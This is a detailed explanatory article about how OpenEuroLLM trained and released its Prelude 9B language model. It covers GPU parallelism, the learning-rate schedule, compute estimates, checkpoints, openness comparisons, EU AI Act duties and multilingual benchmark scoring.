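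Leonardo uses Nvidia A100 GPUs with 64 GB of memory each, according to Sedlák. Prelude's 18 GB of weights fit on one GPU, but training needs much more memory. In the usual setup, each parameter takes up 18 bytes: two for the parameter itself, four for its gradient, and 12 for Adam's two averages and a more precise copy of the parameter. For Prelude, that comes to 164 GB, not counting the intermediate results for the backward pass.

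To divide the work, OpenEuroLLM ran 256 copies of the model, each on different text, and split each copy across the four GPUs of one node, a single computer within Leonardo.

| Part of the machine | GPUs | Sequences per step | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 nodes | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,388,608 |
| One node, with one copy of the model | 4 | 8 | 32,768 |
| One pass through that copy | 4 | 4 | 16,384 |

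Prelude's training used tensor parallelism, which splits a model's matrices across GPUs. Each GPU calculated eight of the 32 attention heads and 3,072 of the 12,288 numbers in the feed-forward step, and held a quarter of each vocabulary table.

Each GPU computes only a partial result for an attention or feed-forward step, so the four GPUs have to add their results together. They do this twice per layer in the prediction pass and twice in the backward pass, or 144 times for the whole network. Each time, the combined result for four sequences is about 134 MB. This traffic is a good reason to keep each copy of the model within one node, where the links between GPUs are much faster than the network between nodes.

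OpenEuroLLM also turned on sequence parallelism, which mainly saves memory. Normalization treats each token separately, so each GPU can process 1,024 of the 4,096 positions instead of repeating the work for all of them.

Each copy processes eight sequences per step, in two groups of four. AMD's *Megatron backend configuration reference* calls such a group a micro-batch, meaning the samples one copy handles in a single forward and backward pass. Smaller groups need less memory because the program can discard the first group's intermediate results before it starts on the second. The program adds up the gradients from both groups, so the result is the same as processing all eight sequences together, apart from rounding.

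Using many copies of the model is called data parallelism. At the end of a step, each GPU has gradients for its quarter of the parameters, based on its node's eight sequences. It averages these with the gradients from the GPUs that hold the same quarter in the other 255 nodes. All copies then make the same update and start the next step with identical parameters.

OpenEuroLLM used Megatron's distributed optimizer, which keeps 256 GPUs from all storing the same Adam averages and doing the same update. Each GPU updates only about 8.9 million parameters and sends the new values to the others. This reduces the memory for parameters, gradients and Adam from 41 GB per GPU to about 14 GB. With the distributed optimizer but no tensor parallelism, each GPU would need about 55 GB, which would leave too little space for the intermediate results.

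Larger models need further ways of dividing the work, such as placing different layers on different GPUs. Prelude is small enough that OpenEuroLLM did not need them. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with about 110 times as many parameters on shared European machines, where the connections between processors were a major obstacle.

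### Warmup, a constant rate and decay

OpenEuroLLM changed the learning rate according to a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. The rate rises for 4,000 steps to a peak of 0.00035, stays there for most of the run, and falls in a straight line over the last 238,476 steps. At step *s*, it is

η(*s*) = 0.00035 × *s* ÷ 4,000, up to step 4,000

η(*s*) = 0.00035, from step 4,000 to step 953,617

η(*s*) = η_end + (0.00035 − η_end) × (1,192,093 − *s*) ÷ 238,476, from then on

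Here η_end is the final learning rate. OpenEuroLLM's description of the checkpoints does not give it, but readers can look it up in the published configuration file. Developers often set it to zero or a tenth of the peak learning rate, so the table shows both.

| Step | Tokens so far | Rate if it ends at zero | Rate if it ends at a tenth of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 17 billion | 0.000175 | 0.000175 |
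| 4,000 | 34 billion | 0.000350 | 0.000350 |
| 953,617 | 8.0 trillion | 0.000350 | 0.000350 |
| 1,072,855 | 9.0 trillion | 0.000175 | 0.000193 |
| 1,100,000 | 9.2 trillion | 0.000135 | 0.000157 |
| 1,192,093 | 10.0 trillion | 0 | 0.000035 |

At step 1,100,000, for example, 92,093 steps remain, or 38.6 percent of the decay phase. If the final rate is zero, the learning rate at that point is 38.6 percent of 0.00035, or about 0.000135.

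Warmup keeps parameter updates small at the start of training, when the parameters are random and Adam's averages are based on only a few batches. Full-sized updates at that point could push the parameters so far off that training never recovers. Warmup took about 0.3 percent of Prelude's run, and the learning rate decay covered about two trillion tokens.

### Why loss falls during annealing

The decay phase is also called annealing. Loss usually drops quickly during this phase, even after a long period of little apparent improvement. The main reason is that each batch is only a small sample of the training text, so random error in its gradients means they point only roughly in the direction that would lower the loss on all text. With a high learning rate, the parameters keep overshooting the best values, back and forth.

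A model with one parameter shows the effect. Suppose the loss is ½*hw*², which is lowest at *w* = 0, and each gradient has a random error with variance σ². Under plain gradient descent, which subtracts η times the gradient at each step, the parameter never settles at zero. After many steps with a small constant rate, its average loss remains above the minimum by about

excess loss ≈ η × σ² ÷ 4

Halving the learning rate therefore halves this part of the loss. The same principle applies to training a nine-billion-parameter network with Adam, though that case is more complicated.

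A low rate from the start would have taken far more steps, because the parameters have to move a long way from their random starting values. The constant phase covers most of that distance, and annealing then removes much of the random error.

The text used for annealing can also lower the loss, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Program code, for example, usually has a lower loss per token than ordinary prose, so adding more of it would lower the training loss even if the model did not improve. OpenEuroLLM's release announcement lists the annealing data separately, which may mean that the mix changed.

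Researchers can measure the effect of the whole phase by testing the versions of the model from before and after it on the same unseen text. To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the data, they would need another run in which the learning rate falls but the data mix stays the same.

### A schedule that lets others continue the run

WSD suits a project that publishes its checkpoints because its learning rate in the constant phase does not depend on the length of the run. Under the older cosine schedule, the rate falls along a curve from its peak to the planned last step, so a checkpoint partway through depends on how long the developers planned to train. Ignoring warmup, a cosine schedule with Prelude's peak rate would be at 0.000175 after five trillion tokens if the run were planned for 10 trillion, and at 0.000299 if it were planned for 20 trillion.

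With WSD, every checkpoint from the constant phase can be the starting point for a shorter run. To find out how good Prelude would have been after about a tenth of its training, a research group could take the checkpoint from step 124,800 and lower the learning rate over the next 31,200 steps, so that annealing again makes up a fifth of the total. This would take about 262 billion tokens and a small fraction of the compute needed for a new run. The group could also try several data mixes for annealing from the same checkpoint.

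The checkpoints that OpenEuroLLM described in July 2026 contain the parameters but not Adam's running averages, so continuing a run from them is slightly harder than resuming it on Leonardo. Adam can rebuild the averages quickly because they depend mostly on the last 10 to 20 steps, and a short new warmup should prevent damage in the meantime.

Checkpoints from the constant phase perform worse than they would after annealing, so comparing one with another developer's finished model would understate Prelude's ability. Differences between two of these checkpoints can also be hard to interpret, because some of the variation is random and annealing would remove it.

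OpenEuroLLM had seen this approach work in smaller models. Nezhurina and colleagues developed reference models with the consortium, using a constant learning rate with a linear decay, and released checkpoints and logs.

### The amount of computing

A common rule estimates the computing needed to train a dense model as

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

In the prediction pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. For Prelude, this gives

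6 × 9,094,607,872 × 10¹³ ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

The rule counts the 1.07 billion parameters in Prelude's input vocabulary table, which need almost no arithmetic because the model only looks up rows in it. The rule also leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which add about 7 percent at a length of 4,096 tokens. Correcting for both gives about 5.2 × 10²³, so the simple estimate is close enough.

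A standard A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the format of Prelude's weights. Together, 1,024 of them would reach about 320 thousand trillion, or 320 petaflops. This is more than the 306 petaflops that Sedlák gives as the theoretical maximum for the whole of Leonardo, because that official figure is for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need and which take the GPUs much longer to process.

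No training run reaches the maximum, because GPUs also spend time exchanging results and moving data in and out of memory. Large runs often reach 30 to 50 percent of it.

| Share of the maximum speed | Seconds per step | Days on 1,024 GPUs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 99 | 2.4 million |
| 30% | 4.8 | 66 | 1.6 million |
| 40% | 3.6 | 49 | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 2.9 | 40 | 1.0 million |

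At 40 percent, a reasonable assumption for a model of this size, the run would take about seven weeks without interruptions. This estimate excludes the context extension, failed attempts and smaller experiments.

OpenEuroLLM gives no running time in its announcement or on its project page, so this estimate still needs checking against the training log, which records throughput. A step would take 1.43 seconds at full speed, so the efficiency is 1.43 divided by the actual number of seconds per step. Leonardo's custom A100s have a somewhat higher maximum speed than standard ones, so their true efficiency would be a little lower than this calculation gives.

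On 22 July 2026, the model was still in training, and the checkpoint from step 124,800 was already public. At 40 percent efficiency, the remaining 90 percent of the steps would have taken at most 44 days, until early September, but the model was released almost three months after that. The run may have been slower or had long breaks, or OpenEuroLLM may have spent the time on the context extension, evaluation and preparing the files.

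The main training run was probably not the consortium's largest use of computing time, since the Tower+ translations, also made on Leonardo, took roughly two and a half times the GPU hours estimated for Prelude. In December 2025, the EU granted the project more than 10 million GPU hours on Leonardo and three other supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). By that estimate, Prelude used about an eighth of that total, although newer GPUs do more computation per hour than A100s.

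### Failures and restarts

OpenEuroLLM has said little about problems during Prelude's training. Its announcement, project page and description of the checkpoints mention no crashes or sudden rises in loss, though a run of this size probably had some.

Thomas van Osch of SURF, the Dutch supercomputing centre, describes the work in a 17-chapter account on OpenEuroLLM's home page, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, where his job title is "HPC head task lead and model babysitter". According to its introduction, the account will explain what happens when something breaks. Two chapters, "Babysitting the run" and "When loss turns upward", cover problems during training, but they come after the chapter on the 32B model, so the problems may have occurred in that run instead of Prelude's.

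Hardware failure is the most predictable problem. All 256 copies have to finish a step before the next one can start, so one broken node stops the entire run. If each node failed once every two years on average, one of the 256 would fail about every three days.

After a failure, the developers replace the node and restart from the last checkpoint. OpenEuroLLM saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens. At 3.6 seconds per step, this meant one every 2.4 hours, so an average failure would lose about 1.2 hours of work. If there were a failure every three days, the run would lose less than 2 percent of its time, plus the time needed to find the fault and restart. Saving more often would reduce the loss, but each full checkpoint also includes the Adam optimizer's data, and well over 100 GB has to be written to Leonardo's shared storage each time.

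Restarts are also normal on public supercomputers, which usually limit how long a job can run. *Training an LLM from scratch* (2025) describes a 7B model trained on a shared machine where the number of available nodes rose and fell with demand. Its training loss chart shows many restarts, counting only those that produced a checkpoint. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a lecture based on runs on the American supercomputers Aurora and Polaris, also presents automatic restarts as a basic part of training at this scale.

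Loss can also rise suddenly even when all the hardware is working. A bad update makes the predictions worse, which can lead to large gradients and further bad updates. Often the model recovers by itself. If it doesn't, developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the text that seems to have caused the trouble, or lower the learning rate.

Marin, an open project, had repeated spikes of this kind while training a 32B model. The model recovered quickly each time, but people disagreed about whether the spikes would ruin the run. The developers eventually fixed them with QK-norm. Prelude had QK-norm from the start, and its cap on gradients gives further protection, so spikes were probably less of a risk than in Marin's original run.

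In more serious cases, the loss or a gradient stops being a valid number, for example when a calculation exceeds the largest value the format can hold. An update based on it would ruin the parameters. By default, AMD's version of Megatron stops the run when this happens. OpenEuroLLM may have used a different setting, but stopping is safer because the last checkpoint is still intact.

Programming errors that don't stop the run can be harder to find. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a subtle bug in tensor parallelism that harmed the training of SmolLM3, a small language model. Prelude also used tensor parallelism, although there is no sign that it had the same bug. A smoothly falling loss curve would not rule out such a bug, because a model can keep improving while learning less than it should. Developers usually find such errors by comparing the run with a smaller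 model or with another program that should give the same results.

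## What was published and what can be checked with it

Outsiders can look for errors like these only if a developer publishes more than the finished model. OpenEuroLLM published most of what went into Prelude, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The main thing missing at release was the text used in the last fifth of the training run.

### What the release contains

OpenEuroLLM's announcement links to the following material:

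| Published item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Finished base model | Run it, test it and train it further |
| Checkpoints from before and after annealing | Measure what the last phase changed |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find out when an ability or an error appeared, or start a new run from the middle |
| Training data for the main phase | Search for a particular text and count sources and languages |
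| Data catalogue and packing program | Follow how documents became training sequences |
| Configuration and training code | Look up the exact settings and use them on another machine |
| Training logs | Look for restarts, changes in speed and sudden rises in loss |
| Evaluation scores and test program | Repeat the tests and compare the results |

The prelude-base repository contains the finished model and the checkpoints from just before and just after annealing. The other intermediate checkpoints are in an older repository called prelude. The announcement contains no explanation of how the finished model differs from the post-annealing checkpoint, but the context extension is the likely difference. The two annealing checkpoints, rather than the finished model, are therefore the ones to compare when measuring the effect of annealing.

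According to a footnote in the announcement, the annealing data is "still being packed" and will be released soon. On 4 December, Cornelißen and GeekRadar still described it as unpublished, and there is no sign that it has appeared since. It may appear soon, because Sedlák reports that the open materials are arriving on GitHub in stages. The footnote does not mention the text used for the context extension.

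The missing part covers about two trillion tokens, as much as all the non-English text in the run. It could matter more than its size suggests, because developers often save their best text for the end of training. But a model can also do well without special annealing text. OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported that its small reference models competed with models trained on far more tokens, although the developers never changed the data mix or added a final phase of high-quality text. Readers can't tell which case is closer to Prelude's without the missing data.

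### Inspecting, repeating and explaining the run

Inspecting the published text takes little computing power. A newspaper can search it for its own articles, and a researcher can search it for test questions. For now, a search can prove that a text was in the training data but not that it was absent, since the text might be among the missing two trillion tokens.

Repeating the run would take much more computing. By the earlier estimate, the whole run took about 1.2 million GPU hours. Outsiders also have the data for only the first four fifths of it. Even with all the data, a second run would not produce identical parameters. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and these differences grow over a million steps. A successful repeat would have a similar loss curve and test scores.

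Repeating only the training between two neighbouring checkpoints would take less compute, around 2,500 GPU hours at the same assumed speed. The published checkpoints lack Adam's running averages, so the result would not match exactly, but a large difference in loss would suggest that the code, data or settings differ from those OpenEuroLLM used.

Inspection and repetition do not explain why the model behaves as it does. GeekRadar gives the example of a later checkpoint that makes fewer grammatical mistakes in Norwegian than an earlier one but gets more names wrong. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find when this happened, and they may find possible causes to investigate in the logs. To establish the cause, they would have to change one thing, such as the share of Norwegian news in the training data, and train again from the earlier checkpoint.

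### Finding the right checkpoint

Each intermediate checkpoint is a branch, a separate version of the files in the repository. The branch name contains the training step, as in "iter_0124800". Multiplying the step by the number of tokens in a batch gives the tokens seen:

124,800 × 8,388,608 = 1,046,898,278,400, or about 1.05 trillion

Saving every 2,400 steps over 1,192,093 steps gives 496 checkpoints, 397 before annealing and 99 during it. At 18.19 GB each, they would take up about 9 terabytes.

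| Step | Tokens seen | Place in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 20 billion | first scheduled checkpoint, during warmup |
| 124,800 | 1.05 trillion | public by July 2026 |
| 952,800 | 7.99 trillion | last scheduled checkpoint before annealing |
| 955,200 | 8.01 trillion | first scheduled checkpoint during annealing |
| 1,190,400 | 9.99 trillion | last scheduled checkpoint |

It is unclear how many of the 496 checkpoints are public. OpenEuroLLM gives no number in its announcement or on its project page, and its July description of the checkpoints only refers readers to the list of branches. Counting those branches would give the current number. In July, all the published checkpoints came from before annealing.

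If most of the checkpoints are public, researchers can quickly find when an error appeared in training. Suppose the finished model gives the wrong capital for a country, but an early checkpoint gives the right one. They can test the checkpoint halfway between the two, then repeat with whichever half contains the change. With 496 checkpoints, this takes about nine tests. The method works only if the error appears once and stays, but a model's answers often switch back and forth during training.

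Checkpoints from before annealing, which OpenEuroLLM labels "not cooled down", also understate what the model had learned, because they still contain random error that annealing removes. Part of any sudden improvement between the last of them and the finished Prelude therefore comes from the lower learning rate rather than from learning new facts. Researchers without the compute to anneal a checkpoint can average the parameters of several neighbouring ones, which takes very little compute and often removes some of the same random error.

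### Tracing shared concepts through training

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) is an example of what researchers can learn from checkpoints. It examined 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B to find out when the model starts to represent the same concept in the same way across languages. This question also matters for Prelude, because its smaller languages depend on knowledge learned from English.

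The method is called activation patching. Suppose a prompt contains five Estonian words with their French translations, followed by "seelik", the Estonian for "skirt". The correct answer is "jupe". Beforehand, the researchers have the model translate the word for "mill" between other languages, for example from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. They record the numbers inside the network at the word's last token, from the tenth layer on, and average them over these translations.

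The researchers then run the Estonian prompt again and replace the numbers for "seelik" with this average. If the model answers "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must contain the concept in a form that works for French, even though none of it came from a French translation. A representation tied to Spanish or Polish should not have this effect. This is better evidence than finding that two languages activate similar parts of the network, because the researchers change the network's internal state and observe the result.

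The main experiment used 256 pairs of nouns and translations into English, Russian and Chinese. The average for translations from French to English, for example, covered 42 language pairs. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, because "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token.

For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted word at least as often as it translated that word correctly in normal translation. This was already true early in training, so the shared concepts seem to form early. The model later became better at using them, but not equally in all languages. The method helped most with translations into English and least with those into Russian, which had less training text than English or Chinese.

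Ordinary translation improved again in the last tenth of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. By then, EuroLLM's developers had switched from translated texts that mostly paired English with another language to texts that link several languages directly. Körner and colleagues suspect that this switch caused the improvement. But the developers also cut web pages from 77 percent of the mix to 46.6 percent and raised high-quality text from 9 percent to 34.4 percent, so it's impossible to tell from the checkpoints whether the switch was the cause.

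Native speakers also checked the answers by hand and found that some apparent gains were not better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" without patching but as "attorney" after patching, because averaging over many languages had removed the "avocado" meaning. In other cases, patching stopped the model from copying a French word, such as "tour", that also exists in English with a different meaning. An automatic score would have counted both kinds of change as improved ability.

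The study covers only single nouns and mainly one small model. When the researchers repeated part of it on the Swiss model Apertus 8B, patching already worked at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, so they had missed the period they wanted to study. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens for EuroLLM and after one billion for the American model OLMo-2. Prelude's first scheduled checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, would be early enough to be useful if OpenEuroLLM has published it.

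Körner and colleagues got EuroLLM's checkpoints from one of its developers. Public checkpoints let any group do or repeat this kind of work without such a contact.

### How open Prelude is compared with other models

The European Open Source AI Index, supported by Dutch research institutions, compares models on 12 criteria. Its founders treat openness as a matter of degree, because many companies call a model open source when they have published only its weights. The most recent list, from 27 August 2026, does not include Prelude.

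The table applies the index's criteria to Prelude's announced release. The other columns follow the index's entries for *Apertus*, *OLMo* and *EuroLLM*, except that the Apertus column also includes a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper published after its September 2025 entry.

| Criterion | Prelude 9B | Apertus 70B | Olmo 3 32B | EuroLLM-22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model data | main phase only | published | published | described, not published |
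| Chat model data | no chat model yet | published | published | published |
| Base model weights | published | published | published | published |
| Chat model weights | not yet | published | published | published |
| Training code | published | published | published | uses a public framework |
| Code documentation | not assessed | good | good | good, for the framework |
| Architecture description | published | published | published | published |
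| Preprint | none announced | yes | yes | yes |
| Peer-reviewed paper | none announced | yes | yes | none found |
| Model card | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Datasheet | sources and languages documented | yes | yes | none found |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Prelude is clearly more open than EuroLLM-22B about the base model's data. EuroLLM's technical report lists the datasets its developers used, but readers can't download the finished mix. Apertus and Olmo 3 are more complete releases than Prelude, mainly because they already include chat models, papers and all their pretraining data. Prelude's coming instruction-tuned version and the annealing data would remove most of that difference.

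A second scale, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, shows the data gap more clearly. It scores a model's data out of three, with two points for fully describing the mix and sharing a substantial part of the data. Prelude's pretraining data would probably get two at present, or one if the unpublished annealing mix counts against it.

*Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) wrongly introduces Prelude as "Europe's first fully open AI model". The Swiss model Apertus came out in September 2025 with its training data, code and weights from many stages of training, and the index ranks it second of more than 100 models. (The index seems to sort its list by openness, since the model labelled least open comes last.) The claim is also wrong for the EU alone, which doesn't include Switzerland. OpenLLM-France published the training text of its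 Lucie-7B model, which is tenth on the list, four places above EuroLLM.

Cornelißen claims more carefully that other open European models came first but that Prelude's degree of openness is new. Apertus is a counterexample to this too. Prelude comes close to OpenEuroLLM's promise of "truly open" models, which covers data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. It will meet the data part of that promise once the annealing text is available.

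### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. Prelude's training took about 5.5 × 10²³, which is above that threshold but far below 10²⁵, the level above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its provider extra safety duties.

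Under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, the provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the two documentation duties. They qualify only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Apache 2.0 meets the licence condition.

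The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory because, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developers complied with copyright law. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, four months before Prelude's release.

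Under the guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator, which for OpenEuroLLM would be Charles University, but it can be the consortium itself. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, so the duties can apply even if nobody sells the model. The checkpoint from step 124,800 was below the 10²³ threshold, which the run passed at about step 218,000. If OpenEuroLLM uploaded later checkpoints during the summer, its duties may have started before December.

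Most people who adapt Prelude will not take on these duties, because someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Prelude, that would mean training on about 3.3 trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Even then, the new provider would have to summarize only the added data.

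### The training-data summary

According to Cornelißen, Prelude's model card includes the required summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* provides the form, which has separate parts for public datasets, privately obtained data, web pages collected by the developer, user data and synthetic text. Developers must also describe how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

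The summary is meant to help people use their rights. For example, a publisher needs to know which crawl a developer used before it can check whether its site was included. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a method for grading these summaries. The method uses 242 questions and gives separate marks for transparency (how well a summary provides the required information) and usefulness to the people affected, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*.

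By December 2026, the lab, which is at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models for which it could find none, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency* page. It had not yet listed Prelude. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* covers 64 summaries, including these:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 90% (A) | 97% (A+) |
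| Luciole Base | 90% (A) | 95% (A+) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 81% (B+) | 85% (B+) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% (C+) | 47% (D+) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 58% (C) | 49% (D+) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54% (C) | 58% (C) |

The researchers chose how much each question counts, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between the top open models and the commercial ones is too large for the weighting to explain. The scores cover only the documents, so a developer that trained its model unlawfully could still score well by describing the training clearly.

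In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reports that many developers mention Common Crawl without saying which batches they used, and that some summaries are so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident. OpenEuroLLM should be able to avoid both problems because it used named collections, several of which document their crawls, and put the summary with the model. People can also search the published data directly, which is more reliable than any summary for the part of the training run the data covers.

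### What the Apache licence does not settle

The Apache 2.0 licence covers only OpenEuroLLM's own work. It can't grant rights to other people's web pages, reports and program code in the training data. If a newspaper article ended up in HPLT 3.0, the newspaper still owns the copyright, and a machine translation of the article in MultiSynt/MT does not change that.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) notes that training sets often include large amounts of copyrighted text, which raises legal questions about the models. In March 2026, OpenEuroLLM classed DCLM, one of Prelude's sources, as "non-permissive". It contrasted DCLM with MixtureVitae, a permissive collection it had helped to create, but MixtureVitae is not among Prelude's announced sources.

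Training on such text can still be legal. EU law allows text and data mining, the automatic analysis of large amounts of text, if the developer has lawful access to the material and the rights holders have not opted out. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes how the developers of Apertus relied on this exception, keeping ordinary web pages but removing pages from older crawls if their owners had since opted out. OpenEuroLLM did not say in its announcement whether it did the same, so the summary's section on opt-outs is the first place to check.

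The exception covers copying for analysis but does not by itself give anyone the right to republish the texts, so sharing a training set is legally harder than training on it. A company that only runs Prelude does not need to copy the training data, but it could still have a legal problem if the model reproduces a long passage from a protected work. Companies that want to redistribute the data should check the terms of each original collection rather than rely on the Apache label alone.

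## How Prelude scores on benchmarks

In OpenEuroLLM's own tests, Prelude scored about the same as Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.5 9B on average across languages, but clearly lower in German. Prelude beat the other fully open models in the German comparison, and in English it did about as well as similar ones. OpenEuroLLM's release announcement and the articles by Cornelißen and GeekRadar describe the results only in words, but the announcement links to a dataset and an online dashboard that contain the scores.

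### Testing a model that can't follow instructions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A base model may continue a question with another question instead of answering it, so testers usually give it a choice of answers and compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

Suppose the test contains this passage: "The museum is closed on Mondays. On other days it opens at ten, except in August, when it opens at nine." The question is when the museum opens on a Tuesday in August. The prompt contains the passage, the question and four answers labelled A to D, and ends with the word "Answer:". The test program then looks up the probability the model assigns to each of the four letters as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer, even if another token was more probable.

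Before the real question, the program often adds a few similar questions with the correct letter filled in. These examples indicate that a letter should follow "Answer:". Nezhurina and colleagues used 0, 5 or 10 examples, depending on the task. Examples can raise scores considerably, so results are comparable only if every model received the same number.

Another method leaves out the letters and measures how probable the model considers the full text of each answer. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities:

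score = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ

Every additional token lowers the sum, so long answers are at a disadvantage. Many tests correct for this by dividing the score by the length of the answer. With made-up numbers for the museum question, the three methods might give these results:

| Answer | Probability of the letter | Score of the full answer | Score per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: At nine | **0.41** | **−2.1** | −0.30 |
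| B: At ten | 0.33 | −2.4 | −0.40 |
| C: At noon | 0.04 | −4.2 | −0.60 |
| D: It is closed all day | 0.07 | −5.0 | **−0.25** |

The first two methods pick A, which is correct. The third picks D, because "all day" is easy to predict after "It is closed". The same model can therefore get a question right or wrong depending on the scoring rule, which is one reason scores from different reports often differ.

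A few tests require the model to write its answers. In CoQA, it answers a series of questions about a passage, and the program compares the model's answers with reference answers. Base models can do this reasonably well because the earlier questions and answers show them the format.

Worked examples also lengthen the prompt, which is a problem for Georgian. If an English reading question with its passage and answers has about 110 words, five examples and the real question come to 660 words, or about 820 tokens with version 1 of the tokenizer. In Georgian, even 500 words would take about 11,500 tokens. That fits easily into the finished model's context, but it is almost three times the 4,096-token context used in the main training run. Researchers who test the earlier checkpoints in Georgian would have to leave out the examples, and might have to shorten the passages too.

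### The multilingual benchmarks

The announcement names five multilingual benchmarks and mentions that there are more.

| Benchmark | Task | Where the questions come from | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Answer a question about a short passage | English questions in human translation | 25% |
| Global MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | English questions, mostly in machine translation with some human corrections | 25% |
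| INCLUDE | Answer exam questions, many about a country or region | Local exams in their original languages | 25% |
| MultiBLiMP | Prefer a correct sentence to one with a grammatical error | Sentences from each language | 50% |
| xHellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a text | Translated English questions | 25% |

Belebele covers 122 language variants, and its passages come from FLORES-200, the collection OpenEuroLLM also used to compare its tokenizers. According to *TildeOpen 30b*, Tilde's page for its 30-billion-parameter model, annotators wrote the questions to distinguish between levels of comprehension. The 900 questions are the same in every language, so a model's Finnish score is fairly easy to compare with its French one.

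Global MMLU is based on MMLU, an American collection of exam questions. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes how Global MMLU's developers translated the questions by machine and then had community volunteers review the results. OpenAI paid professional translators for its own version, MMMLU, which covers only 14 languages. Translation errors make the test harder for every model, so they distort comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models. The subject matter also stays American in translation. More than a tenth of the original questions come from a test of US professional law.

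INCLUDE avoids this problem because its questions come from real exams in 44 languages, including school exams, professional qualifications and driving tests. But the exams differ between languages, so a higher score in Greek than in Hungarian may mean that the model is better at Greek or that the Greek exams are easier.

MultiBLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Die Kinder spielen im Garten" ("The children are playing in the garden") and the same sentence with the singular verb "spielt". The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The test suits base models well because it needs no instructions, examples or answer letters. However, it covers only agreement, for example between a subject and its verb, and good models score close to the maximum.

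Several translated versions of HellaSwag exist, and the announcement doesn't specify which one "xHellaSwag" refers to. *Towards Cross-Lingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) covers versions made with language models or with DeepL, a commercial translation service. It defends machine translation on the grounds that writing new tests by hand is slow and expensive, the tests soon become too easy for newer models, and comparing languages requires the same questions in each.

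Translated tests also favour models trained mainly on English. OpenEuroLLM found in 2025 that a small model trained on largely English text beat EuroLLM-1.7B on a multilingual version of MMLU, even though EuroLLM was designed for European languages. Prelude could benefit in the same way on Global MMLU. INCLUDE is a better test of local knowledge, and MultiBLiMP is a better test of grammar, but neither measures whether a longer text sounds natural.

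### Where Prelude wins and loses

Cornelißen went through the charts on Prelude's model card, and that account has the most detail on how the models rank:

| Tests | Prelude's result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual average | About level with Qwen3.5 9B | Cornelißen |
| Decontaminated English tests | "Broadly competitive" with fully open models of similar size | OpenEuroLLM |
| German average | Ahead of EuroLLM 1.5 9B, Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but noticeably behind Qwen3.5 9B | Cornelißen |
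| Norwegian and Finnish | Detailed results published, no ranking in the announcement | OpenEuroLLM |

Prelude's wins over EuroLLM 1.5 9B and Apertus 8B mean more than its wins over Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, because the developers of the first two also aimed at many languages. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, more than two years before Prelude, and Olmo 3 7B is mainly an English model, so a new model for European languages should beat both in German. EuroLLM 1.5 9B is probably the updated 9B model introduced in *EuroLLM-22B*. Prelude's win over it matters most to developers choosing between EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM.

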